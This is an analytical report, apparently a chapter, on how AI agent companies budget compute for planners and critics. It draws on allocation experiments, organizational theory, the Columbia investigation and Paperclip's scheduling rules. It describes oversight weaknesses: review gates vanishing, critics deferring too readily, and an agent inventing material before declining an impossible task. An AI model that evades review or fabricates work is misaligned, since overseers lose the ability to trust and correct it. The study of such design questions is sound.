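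| | Multiplicative rule | 20.3% | 23.7% | 36.8% | 19.3% |

On the harder problems, the model gave refinement too little. This is the experiment's best support for the idea that checking gets too little of the budget, although refinement, like ChatDev's review phase, includes rewriting. On easy problems with very small budgets, the model did the opposite, keeping nearly half the budget for refinement at the expense of the three earlier phases. The evidence that this was also a mistake is weaker. The additive rule beat the model there, by 96.1% to 94.5%, but the multiplicative rule shifted the budget in the same direction without a significant gain.

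A test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, used a pipeline that gave a quick answer, researched sub-questions and then combined the two. Here the model neglected a different role, the combining step, which got only 11% of the budget while the quick answer got about 67%. The additive rule gave the three steps 31%, 39% and 30%, and kept 92.4% of the unlimited pipeline's quality, compared with 82.9% for the model's split. An equal split did as well as the rule on this test, but on the coding problems it did worse than the model's own split. Because the neglected role varied between tasks, the results suggest that the model divides its budget in much the same way whatever the task, rather than having a general bias against critics.

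Poor knowledge of the phases does not fully explain this habit. When the researchers gave the model the same curves the procedure used and asked it to divide the money, it still scored about 4 points lower than the multiplicative rule on a 100-point scale. Asking it to reason step by step did not help either. The model also left 30% of its money unspent, compared with 20% under the rules, so a role can run short even when the company finishes under budget. Most of the model's unspent money was in phases that could not use their full share.

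Independent random errors in the curves' $a$ and $b$, with a standard deviation of 50%, lowered the rules' score by only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. When errors of that size were strongly correlated, the rules lost their advantage over the model's own split. Swapping the curves among the phases of a task lowered the score by 2.6 points. A systematic mistake about a critic's value is more like these last two cases than like random noise.

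Estimating the curves also costs about a third as much as the budget itself at the tighter setting, and the main comparison leaves this cost out. When the estimate had to come from the same budget, the rules kept a small advantage at 80% of usual cost, but at 50% the advantage on HotpotQA was no longer significant. A cheaper method did nearly as well on the coding problems. It runs the pipeline a few times with no limit, records each phase's share of the spending, and keeps those shares when money is tight. This method gave refinement a 70.8% share, beat the model's split, and tied with the additive rule. Unrestricted spending may therefore help a company check whether a cap has squeezed one role more than others.

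### How much checking to buy

The value of checking also depends on the size of the total budget. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of spending a fixed amount of compute on competition mathematics. A model can write many solutions and take the most common answer, or write fewer, check each one several times and choose the one with the best score. Voting did better at small budgets. With a small Llama model, checking needed eight times the compute to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

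By the first-dollar test, the critic should have received no budget until the total budget was large, because checking helped too little below that point. A better critic becomes worthwhile at a smaller budget. A verifier trained for the job needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same performance. Leaving out the critic also requires an alternative, such as majority voting, which works when answers can match exactly, as numbers do. A company cannot take a majority vote among five different long-term plans in the same way.

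Singhi and colleagues found that, once checking was worth the compute, the best number of solutions grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.57}$, and the best number of checks per solution grew as $C^{0.39}$. The total number of checks is the product of the two, so it grows as $C^{0.96}$, almost in proportion to the budget. With ten times the compute, a company would write 3.7 times as many solutions, check each 2.5 times as often, and run 9.1 times as many checks in all.

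Checking therefore takes a growing share of compute. In their main setup, a check is twice as long as a solution, so the total compute for $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each is proportional to $S(1+2V)$. Raising $V$ from 4 to 10 increases the share spent on checking from 89% to 95%. After a tenfold increase in compute, a manager who misread the exponent and let the total number of checks grow only as $C^{0.39}$ would run about a quarter of the checks that the rule recommends.

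These exponents come from mathematics problems, and other tasks can behave differently. For the two other models that Singhi and colleagues tested, the exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for one and 0.69 and 0.43 for the other. Each of these pairs adds up to more than 1, so if the trend continued, the checks would eventually use more compute than the budget allows. The exponents are therefore best taken as descriptions of the range tested.

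A more basic difficulty is that verifiers make mistakes, and often the same mistake twice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of submitting a correct answer when a system writes $N$ candidates and picks at random among those the verifier accepts:

$$P_N = \frac{c}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate, and $c$ is the chance that a candidate is both accepted and correct. Suppose 30% of a worker's attempts are correct, and the critic accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then $c = 0.27$ and $s = 0.48$. The success rate is 27% with one attempt and 52% with four, but more attempts can never raise it above $c/s$, or 56%. If the critic accepted only 10% of the wrong answers, the limit would be 79%. After the first few attempts, this company should spend its money on a more accurate critic rather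 than on more attempts.

Calling the same critic more often may not make it more accurate. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges to compare one call with a majority vote of nine. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, the vote raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the majority vote confirmed those errors, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

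No fixed rule worked in all of Iyengar's settings. Using one judge call per candidate was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but fell 2.6 points short of the best allocation on GPQA. Always using nine calls fell short of the best allocation on both. A rule adapted from the exponents of Singhi and colleagues was nearly ideal on MATH-500, 1.2 points short on GPQA, and 12 points short in a simulation with other mathematics problems, where it picked a model too large for small budgets. The adapted rule had to choose a model as well as divide compute, so its failure does not refute the original finding, but a company should not copy the exponents into a different setting.

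Iyengar got the formula to work by running a pilot, fitting it to a sample of tasks with known answers, typically with 32 attempts at each, and then using it to choose allocations for new tasks. The best version in each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 points of the ideal. An organization can run such a pilot for a critic that checks code against tests, but not for a strategist whose plan takes a year to succeed or fail, so the strategist's budget will probably depend on someone's judgment for longer.

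The experiments also showed a limit of using separate curves for each role. On a set of real software repairs, a single attempt by an agent fixed 32.5% of the problems. Adding a verifier that rejected doubtful repairs lowered this to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct repairs and the budget didn't allow a second attempt. When more attempts were allowed, the best policy used the verifier and applied it more strictly. The verifier's value therefore depends on what the worker can still do after a rejection, which neither of the two budget rules fully represents. This is why moving tokens from workers to reviews can fail even when the reviews are good.

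### Who pays for an overrun

A role can also get less compute than planned after the budget is divided. Many pipelines run their roles in sequence on one shared budget, with the critic near the end. If the earlier roles use more compute than expected, the critic gets only what is left.

Suppose the manager follows the multiplicative rule with a $1.00 budget and expects the planner and worker to spend $0.77, leaving $0.23 for the critic. If the first two run 20% over, they spend $0.92 and leave the critic less than $0.08, a third of what the manager intended. At 30% over, they leave nothing. In general, the fraction of its budget that the last role loses equals the percentage overrun times the earlier roles' planned spending, divided by the last role's planned spending. The same percentage overrun therefore takes a larger fraction of the last role's budget when its planned share is smaller.

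Language models seem likely to produce overruns of this kind. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, web-style search questions, software repairs and warehouse management. They first recorded each run without asking for forecasts. Then they replayed it to the same model one step at a time, asking it to estimate a range for how much more budget the task would need or to say that the task was impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high.

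Task success was only weakly related to forecast quality. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping each run at the first forecast of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it would have lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If the roles shared a budget, those tokens could have gone to later roles.

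Lin and colleagues tested single agents, so it is an inference that low forecasts would leave a critic with too little budget. The inference holds only if the roles share one budget and run in order, and nobody has reserved part of it for the last role. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's pipeline caps each phase separately, so an expensive planning phase could not use up the refinement budget. However, when a phase finishes early, some of its budget goes unused.

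Looking ahead is another form of protection. The planner in *FUTUREWEAVER* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes several next steps and sketches how the task might continue after each one. It estimates the cost of these continuations from past runs and discards any that exceed the remaining budget. Steps with more remaining continuations score higher. On GAIA, a benchmark of research-style questions that require tools, the method answered 48.15% correctly with a budget of $0.50 per question. A manager that had the same agents and information about its budget, but did not look ahead in this way, answered 43.20% correctly.

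Part of that gain comes from other features of the planner, which also favors steps that appeared in successful past runs. With the look-ahead alone, accuracy was 46.91%. Jung and colleagues motivate the design by noting that agents may spend too much on early steps, but they did not measure this. Their cost data instead show that the competing methods left much of the larger budgets unspent. A manager that stops early can leave a final check without funding, as can one that overspends, but only overspending will trigger a budget alarm.

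### Stronger models and shorter contexts

Dollars are a rough measure of what a role receives, because a company can also choose which model the role runs on. Some designs give the stronger models to planners and critics. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) first chooses the best set of models that a budget allows, and then chooses how the agents will work together. If the arrangement has a planner, the planner gets the strongest model. Any critics get the strongest of the remaining models, and workers get the rest.

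BAMAS shows that budget-conscious design does not always give these roles too little compute, but only for arrangements that include them. The program that picks the arrangement was trained on past runs and rewarded for correct answers and for saving money. When the budget was tight, it mostly chose arrangements without a critic. It used critics more often when the budget was larger, and overall it chose the critic arrangement for 69.8% of the problems in a difficult mathematics set. It never chose the arrangement with a planner.

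Leaving those roles out probably saved money without reducing accuracy on these tasks. On a set of short programming problems, BAMAS matched the accuracy of the best competing system (82.6% compared with 82.2%) at 86% lower cost. Yang and colleagues attribute the planner's absence to its cost and to the risk that one poor plan will derail the whole task. But the tasks were school mathematics and small Python functions, each rewarded separately. The reward couldn't reflect a plan's benefits over many tasks, so the result is weak evidence about strategists in a company meant to run for years.

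Organizations can also ration context by role. *RCR-Router* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) limits each agent to 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens from a shared memory, depending on its role, the stage of the task and its recent use. It then fills that space with the records that score as most relevant per token. Compared with giving every agent the whole memory, this cut token use by 35% on average and improved results, with the score on HotpotQA rising from 74.6 to 83.6 out of 100. Less context can evidently be better for a role, and an agent that reads less than the others may be missing only irrelevant records.

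How the system judges relevance matters a lot for critics. Liu and colleagues trained their scoring model on logs of earlier runs, counting records that contributed to a success as relevant and contradicted records as irrelevant. This suits an agent that has to assemble an answer, but a critic may need the contradicted records, because a conflict between two statements is often the first sign of an error. The token limit could also matter, since a reviewer cannot fit 20,000 tokens of code into a 4,096-token allowance. The 35% average saving does not show which role was cut the most.

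## Field studies of human organizations: planners, critics and safety offices

People, like agents with token limits, can consider only a little at a time. Their limited attention, memory and reasoning capacity keep them from comparing every option before they decide, a condition called *bounded rationality*. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) builds a general theory of organizations on this idea. In their account, organizations cope by splitting large problems into smaller ones and giving each to someone who can handle it. A group can then do what none of its members could do alone, but each member sees only part of the whole, and some work may get nobody's attention.

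Research on companies and public agencies describes several ways planners and checkers end up short of time, money or influence. Much of it is decades old, and some is theory rather than observation. But unlike most tests of AI agents, it covers years of real work, long enough for skipped maintenance or an outdated plan to cause damage.

### Routine work drives out planning

March and Simon predicted that people who have both routine and open-ended tasks will tend to do the routine ones first, even when they are not short of time overall. They called this a "Gresham's Law" of planning, after the rule that bad money drives out good. In their account, it happens because routine work usually has explicit deadlines and everybody knows what would count as finishing it. The question of whether the software will still suit the clinics in five years has no deadline or agreed end point, so people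 would tend to work first on a clinic's request for text-message rescheduling, which has both.

In the queueing examples, the strategist waited because the shared model was busy, so a faster model would have helped. March and Simon's prediction applies even when there is time for everything, so extra capacity would not be enough. They also argued that an organization whose staff is fully occupied with existing programs will start new ones slowly, which is one reason to give planning to a separate unit. Their prediction about planning is one of many testable statements their book draws from earlier research, and they did not include a measurement of how much planning people lose.

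The example company already has a separate strategist, but that agent still depends on another agent to call it. The manager may have to choose between calling the strategist and assigning a clinic's request, which has a nearer deadline and a clearer goal.

### Which issues reach a decision

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), Ocasio argued that a company's response to an issue depends on where the issue comes up. Decision-makers act on what they notice, and the company's meetings, reports and review procedures, which he called channels, determine what they notice.

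Suppose the example company's critic finds a bug that lets two patients book the same slot. If the critic attaches a warning to the pending release, the manager reads it while deciding whether to ship, but if the critic puts the same warning in a weekly summary, the manager reads it after the clinics have the code.

Ocasio's article is theoretical, but an older simulation shows how simple rules can produce such an effect. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Cohen, March and Olsen drew on studies of universities, where goals are often unclear and people drift in and out of decisions. They compared an upcoming decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems they have at the time.

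Each run of the simulation had ten decision-makers, ten decisions and 20 problems, and lasted 20 periods. One decision and two problems entered in each of the first ten periods. In every period, each decision-maker worked on at most one decision, and each problem was attached to at most one. Decision-makers and problems both went to the available decision that seemed closest to completion. A decision was complete once the effort spent on it covered the total effort required by the problems attached to it at that moment.

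The researchers varied four features: the workload, the distribution of energy among the decision-makers, the rules about which people could take part in which decisions, and the rules about which problems could be raised in which decisions. They tested every combination of three settings for each feature and four orders of arrival, for a total of 324 runs.

In principle, the decision-makers always had enough energy to solve every problem, from three times the amount required at the lightest load to exactly enough at the heaviest. On average they still left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved, but only one of the ten decisions unmade. About 60% of decisions solved no problems. Some were made before any problem was attached to them, which the researchers called *oversight*. Others stalled until their problems moved to a more promising decision and were then made with nothing left to solve, which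 the researchers called *flight*. These two outcomes made up 45% of decisions at the lightest load and 64% at the heaviest.

Importance had a limited effect. The table covers runs with a hierarchy, in which important problems could be raised in more decisions, or only senior people could make the important decisions.

| | Arrived early | Arrived late |
|---|---|---|
| Important problems solved | 46% | 44% |
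| Unimportant problems solved | 48% | 25% |
| Important decisions that solved no problem | 86% | 65% |
| Unimportant decisions that solved no problem | 54% | 60% |

Importance clearly improved a problem's chance of being solved only if the problem arrived late. Important decisions solved problems less often than minor decisions did, especially when the important decisions came up early.

Cohen and colleagues found that organizations made nearly every decision but solved almost no problems when any problem could be attached to any decision and each decision had a single decision-maker. Such an organization would score well if judged by the number of tickets it closed. Software that lets any agent comment on a ticket but gives each ticket only one owner has a similar structure.

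The simulation cannot show how often real organizations behave like this. Its central rule, which sends people and problems to whatever seems nearly finished, resembles shortest-job-first scheduling and probably accounts for much of the result. The runs do show that spare capacity is not enough to get problems solved, because even an important problem goes unsolved if it is not attached to a decision when somebody makes it.

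### Measured work displaces unmeasured work

Even when an issue reaches the right person, that person may neglect it in favor of something easier to count. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Merton described how bureaucracies need reliable behavior, so they train and reward officials for following rules, and some officials come to treat the rules as the goal. He called this the *displacement of goals*. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot who had flown Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years, even though he had spent part of that time in Antarctica on Byrd's American expedition.

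Merton's explanation depends on officials growing attached to rules. Holmström and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that pay alone can have a similar effect. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some results better than others. Consider the case of two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure and reward. If the tasks are equally tiring and the units are scaled suitably, the best bonus per unit of measured output is

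$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - c\,B_2}{1 + r\sigma^2(1-c^2)}.$$

$B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and $B_2$ is the same for the unmeasured task. $c$, between 0 and 1, describes how strongly effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. The denominator accounts for risk, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement and $r$ is the employee's dislike of unpredictable pay. The key term is $-cB_2$. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, so the best bonus shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable.

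Suppose $c$ is 0.5, measurement is exact, and the employee would put two units of effort into each task without a bonus. A bonus of 1.5 raises effort on the measured task to 4 and lowers effort on the unmeasured task to 1. With a bonus of 3, effort is 6 on the measured task and 0 on the unmeasured one. Total effort grows each time, so the employer may think the bonus is working while effort on the unmeasured task falls to zero. If $B_1$ is 3, the best bonus is 3 when the unmeasured task is worthless, 1.5 when it is worth as much as the measured one, and zero when it is worth twice as much.

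Holmström and Milgrom used the model to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure part of the output. The model also implies that employers should put hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. Giving the critic a separate role follows that advice, but it protects the critic's work less if a manager whose own target is completing requests controls the critic's budget.

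### How pressure for output reduces prevention

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied what happens after a factory raises this week's output by skipping maintenance. Over a decade, they did more than a dozen in-depth case studies in industries such as semiconductors, cars and oil, using observation, interviews, archives and performance data.

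Repenning and Sterman's model treats output as the time people spend working multiplied by capability, which is how much good work an hour produces. Prevention and improvement raise capability and neglect lowers it, both after a delay that may be a few months for simple machinery and several years for product development. When output falls short of its target, managers push for more work. Once people have no spare hours, they take time from maintenance, training or documentation, and output rises at once. Capability declines later, output falls short again, and managers push harder. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the *capability trap*.

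For example, suppose a team works 40 hours a week, spends eight of them on prevention, and finishes one request per remaining hour. If it drops prevention, it finishes 40 requests in the first week instead of 32. If capability then falls by 2% a week, a report after 13 weeks will show 11% more finished requests than under the old schedule, although weekly output is already below the old level. Total output stays ahead of the old schedule for 24 weeks. If the team resumes prevention then, its weekly output will first fall further, from about 25 requests to 20.

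Managers often draw the wrong lesson from extra output because they cannot see where it comes from. Repenning and Sterman illustrate this with a manager who presses for six more productive hours per person each week. The workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting improvement work. The manager credits the pressure with all six hours and so overestimates its effect by a factor of three. When capability declines months later, the obvious explanation to the manager is that the workers are slacking again.

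The same pressure can defeat a program meant to relieve it. At one company, a general manager wanted a new product development process that would raise throughput by 50% in two years. The company launched many new projects because it expected these gains. Engineers had to learn the new tools while doing their normal work, and they took shortcuts to meet deadlines. Managers blamed a lack of discipline, while one engineer said the process was good and hoped to work someday on a project that used it. Engineers at another firm also hid bad news. They called their weekly progress review the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's problem would come out first.

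Repenning and Sterman developed the theory from two improvement programs at a carmaker, and they report seeing the same dynamics in almost every organization they studied. The case studies had no control groups, so they are better evidence for the sequence of events than for the size of each effect. Other research they cite suggests that prevention was worthwhile, because companies that committed seriously to total quality management, a set of methods for removing the causes of defects, outperformed their competitors. Even so, fewer than 10% of Fortune 1000 companies had well-developed programs.

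### NASA's safety organization and the loss of Columbia

A large piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 81 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003, and struck the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

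NASA's safety offices had long depended on the programs they checked. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission called the agency's safety system "silent" and recommended an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters office that year but did not give it that authority. In 1990, the US General Accounting Office found that safety offices at NASA's field centers still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. It recommended central funding, but NASA never introduced it.

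By 2003, a program's budget affected how much safety work it could buy from a center's safety office. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the shuttle program's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade. NASA had also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. The program's manager, who was responsible for overall shuttle safety, had one safety staff member. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 hazards that could each destroy a shuttle and its crew, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

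Independence was weak even where the organization chart provided for it. One official held four safety roles that spanned the Johnson Space Center, the shuttle program and headquarters. He advised the program's manager on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so the review relied on him to assess his own work.

Photo analysts outside the safety organization raised the alarm during the flight. They noticed the strike the day after launch and asked for military images of the wing in orbit. Two more requests followed within the week, but NASA obtained no images. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Three involved a manager from the headquarters safety office, who asked two senior safety officials, and later the head of space flight, about getting images. The safety officials took no action.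 The head of space flight agreed to accept a military offer of images, but only at low priority, and the military took none.

The highest-ranking safety representative at headquarters deferred to the shuttle program's managers. Safety staff attended the meetings of all three groups that dealt with the strike, but the board described them as "largely silent". Twelve days after launch, the safety staff's console log contained only two mentions of the strike.

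Engineers who were worried about the wing had trouble reaching the people who could act. They sent their formal request for images through their own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took it for a technical wish rather than an operational need. This fits Ocasio's argument about channels. A 40-minute damage briefing became a three-minute item at the mission's management meeting. Safety was still one of NASA's goals, but in practice managers wanted proof that the strike was dangerous rather than proof that the shuttle was safe. The engineers could not show that the strike was dangerous without the images.

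The board compared NASA with organizations that keep safety decisions separate from cost and schedule. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which encourages minority opinions, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation independently verifies launch readiness for the Air Force. Launches with its involvement failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The rockets and missions differ, so independent checking may explain only part of that gap. The board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule and the sole power to waive technical standards.

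The investigation drew on budgets, job descriptions, logs and emails, so it is strong evidence of how NASA's safety organization worked. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened under a different one, because dozens of earlier flights landed safely under much the same system and nobody can repeat Columbia's mission with an independent safety office. Lack of money also seems an incomplete explanation. Safety staff were present when managers discussed the foam strike, so a larger staff without the authority to order images might have changed little.

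### Do these findings apply to AI agents?

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that organizational theory is a good guide to designing groups of agents. A context window limits what an agent can consider, much as attention limits a person, so the division of work and information determines what each agent can notice. Software can enforce that division more strictly than an office can, because a human reviewer may break a rule against consulting certain documents, while an agent without access to them is unable to read them.

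Waites built a writing system on this idea. One agent drafts a text, another checks it against the sources, and a critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. Across 474 small projects, the fact-checking agent judged 52% of the documents it reviewed to be fabricated. The system completed 69% of the projects, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. When given an impossible assignment, it invented material at first, but over five rounds it shifted to declining the task and proposing alternatives.

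These results suggest that separate checkers can influence a draft, but they are weaker evidence that the structure caused the improvement. Waites observed one system, running on one family of models, without a comparison group. A single agent with several chances to check its own work might also have improved its drafts.

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, also favor borrowing from organization science, but they regard a group of agents as fundamentally different from a human organization. They count a principle as useful only if a system performs better with it, on average over a set of tasks, than with a baseline principle. As with the budget curves, a critic would look worthless if performance were measured only by finished requests.

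How well a finding transfers to AI agents depends largely on how much it depends on human motives. The table shows where each mechanism might have a counterpart among agents.

| Finding about people | Cause among people | Possible cause among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work drives out planning | Deadlines and clear goals attract attention | New tickets wake agents, while outdated plans do not |
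| Issues need the right channel | Meetings and reporting lines filter information | Context rules select the messages that a manager reads |
| Measured work displaces unmeasured work | Pay, promotion and attachment to rules | Training rewards and scores that engineers use to choose prompts |
| Output crowds out prevention | Targets take time from maintenance | Workers' calls use up the budget for tests and code cleanup |

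Human motives are prominent in the NASA case. Engineers told investigators that they feared ridicule for raising contrary views, and safety experts' jobs depended on the programs they oversaw. An agent has no job to lose, but part of the problem would remain even without such fears. If reviews come out of the example company's manager's own budget and the manager has a target for finished requests, it can order fewer reviews, however frank the critic is.

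Agents may also stay silent because they agree too readily. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) found groupthink in experiments with agent teams, and notes that agents tend to agree with what others tell them even when it is wrong. A critic that accepts a manager's claim that a release is safe would behave much like NASA's silent safety staff, though for a different reason.

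Incentive theory applies less directly to AI agents. A language model gets no bonus while it works, so Holmström and Milgrom's theory does not describe its choices during a task. Developers may have rewarded measurable results during training, and engineers may keep the prompts that score best. Both practices could shift effort toward measured work, but Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus would not predict by how much.

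Formal responsibility may also affect agents less than people. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, varied which member of a team was accountable for the result while keeping the method of collaboration fixed. The assignment mattered only when the accountable agent handled the final product, and only because it changed which model did the work. The best choice of accountable agent also differed between model families. The samples were small, but the results suggest that titles copied from a human company's organization chart would not have the same effect among agents.

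Agents are easier to copy than people. NASA could not quickly replace the experienced staff it had lost. A company with spare compute can start a second critic immediately, but human reviewers remain scarce. Xian and colleagues point out that resources that cannot be copied, such as good managers, also limit the growth of human firms.

Copied critics also tend to make the same mistakes, as Iyengar's judges often did on mathematics problems. If each of two critics misses a fraction $p$ of errors, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, together they miss

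$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two critics each miss 20% of errors, both miss the same error 4% of the time when their misses are independent and 12% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Human colleagues also share blind spots, but two copies of one model reading the same material probably share more.

Engineers can, however, run experiments on agents that would be impossible with people. Lattimer and colleagues observe that agents can go back to an earlier state, replay a task or branch off to try an alternative. An engineer could run a simulated month of the example company twice from the same starting point, once with a separate budget for the critic and once without. This could separate the effect of funding from the effect of authority, which the Columbia investigation could not do. The simulation would have to cover enough time for neglect to cause problems. In the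 team that dropped prevention, a test that stopped after 13 weeks would have favored the wrong policy.

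## Agent-company software: its scheduling rules and its activity logs

A simulated month of the example company would have to run on actual agent-company software, whose rules would partly determine how often the strategist and the critic work. Paperclip, for example, wakes agents when they have tasks and stops them when they reach their spending caps. OneManCompany holds each result until a supervisor accepts it. In AutoGen, a language model can select which agent goes next.

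The table shows what happens in each system to a strategist with no assigned task and to a critic whose budget has run out. "Documented" marks statements from the systems' documentation or papers, and "inferred" marks what probably follows from them.

| System | Strategist with no task | Critic with no budget left |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip | Stays idle by default; with a timer, it wakes and exits (documented) | Stops until a user raises the cap or the month ends (documented); changes wait or go out unreviewed, depending on a setting (inferred) |
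| OneManCompany | Stays idle (inferred) | Cannot run out alone, because the whole project pauses (documented) |
| AutoGen group chat | Speaks only if the selecting model picks it (documented), which may be rare (inferred) | May miss its turn if the conversation reaches its limit first (inferred) |

### What wakes an agent in Paperclip

Paperclip is open-source software for running a company of agents with job titles, reporting lines, monthly budgets and a ticket system. The human user acts as the board of directors, and the chief executive agent cannot carry out a strategy until the user has reviewed it. Agents work in short bursts called heartbeats. Between heartbeats, they take no action and use no budget.

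According to Paperclip's *Heartbeats & Routines*, four kinds of event can start an agent's heartbeat. Someone can assign the agent a task or comment on one it already has. A user can wake it manually, or another agent can pass it work. A *routine*, a job with a schedule or an outside trigger, can create a task for it. Finally, a timer can go off, the only one of the four events that wakes an agent when nothing else has happened.

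In Paperclip's guide, new agents have the timer switched off by default, mainly to avoid cost and clutter. Five agents that wake every five minutes produce 60 runs an hour, and there may be no work for most of those runs. Paperclip's home page, however, shows agents waking on a schedule, with a content writer every four hours and a social media manager every 12. The two pages may describe different versions. A strategist would run regularly on the home page's schedule, but under the guide's default it would run only when given a task.

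When an agent wakes, it fetches its task list, sorted by priority. It continues work in progress before starting anything new, except that a task that triggered the heartbeat can go first. This keeps agents from abandoning half-finished work. It could also delay planning if one agent is both manager and strategist, because "revise the plan" would wait behind every request already under way. March and Simon predicted a similar effect on planning for people who have both routine and open-ended work.

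### A strategist without a ticket

If the example company moved to Paperclip, kept the default settings and never set up a weekly planning job, the strategist would never run. The dashboard would still show it as "active", the same status it would show for a worker that is idle between tasks.

Switching on the timer would probably not help a strategist. Paperclip's *Debug a stuck heartbeat* covers the case of an agent that wakes, posts no comment and exits within seconds. It attributes this to an empty task list combined with a timer, and recommends turning the timer off. That is good advice for a worker, but a strategist is supposed to look for problems that nobody has filed a ticket about, so an empty list doesn't show that it has nothing to do. Turning off its timer would save some tokens but leave it with no way to wake itself.

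A routine is the better remedy. "Revise the plan every Monday at nine" creates a weekly task that wakes the strategist. By default, however, Paperclip skips the run if the server is down on Monday morning. After two consecutive missed Mondays, the plan is three weeks old before the strategist looks at it again. Skipping is harmless for a daily summary, since the next one comes a day later, but the same default applies to monthly and quarterly plans, where a missed run delays the revision by a month or a quarter. An alternative setting makes up missed runs, up to a limit.

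Paperclip also searches for stalled work. According to Paperclip's *Auto-Create Recovery Tasks*, the search starts from tasks that are blocked or in review, follows each one back to whatever is holding it up, and flags the chain if nobody is responsible for the next step. This search would presumably never find a planning review that nobody scheduled, because the review has no task and blocks no other task.

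Paperclip does protect the company's goal in another way. Each task can link to its parent task and to the goal it serves, and the standard procedure has agents read those parent tasks before starting. Workers can therefore see what their work is for even if the strategist never runs. But they see only the last written version of the goal and plan, which is of limited help if the clinics' needs have changed since January.

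A strategist in Paperclip seems more likely to sit idle because nothing wakes it than because its budget runs out. Paperclip's *Costs and Budgets* advises that critical agents, such as the chief executive and chief technology officer, may need higher budgets than the agents that carry out tasks. In the sample company on the home page, the chief executive gets $60 of a $240 monthly budget, twice as much as either coder. None of the company's six agents is a dedicated critic.

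### A critic that reaches its spending cap

Paperclip's *Set a monthly budget and enforce it* describes how a user can cap an agent's monthly spending. By default, the software warns at 80% of the cap and stops the agent at 100%, even if the company has money left. This prevents one runaway agent from using up the company's whole budget. The stop cancels the run in progress, so a critic stopped halfway through a review would have spent money without reaching a verdict. A stopped agent keeps its assigned tasks and can resume when the user raises the cap or the next month begins.

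Suppose the critic has a monthly cap of $25 and each review costs 50 cents, enough for 50 reviews. If the workers finish 100 changes that month at an even pace, the critic stops on about the 15th. The cap applies however valuable the next review would be, so the result can fail the first-dollar test.

The other 50 changes would wait for the critic if their tasks have the optional review stage described in Paperclip's *Execution Policy* turned on. Otherwise, they could go straight to the clinics. When a worker marks a task with this stage as done, the software changes its status to "in review" and reassigns it to the reviewer. Only that reviewer can approve the work or send it back. Paperclip's *Task Watchdogs* adds that even an agent assigned to watch over the task cannot bypass the stage. The only requirement that applies to every task is that the agent that did the work must leave a comment.

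Review is therefore a gate if somebody filled in the "Reviewer" field when creating the task, and advisory otherwise. This difference mattered a great deal in the queueing examples. A monthly count of finished tasks would be higher without the reviewer, because no tasks would be waiting for review.

A review stage can also disappear, because the software removes any stage that has no valid participant when it saves a task's policy. If no stages remain, it discards the policy. New tasks might therefore close without review if the company deleted its only critic and a script kept naming that critic as the reviewer. Paperclip's guide doesn't specify whether an agent stopped by its budget counts as a valid participant. It is also unclear whether naming a second reviewer would help, because the software picks one participant to act, and the guide doesn't describe a switch to another if the first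 one stops.

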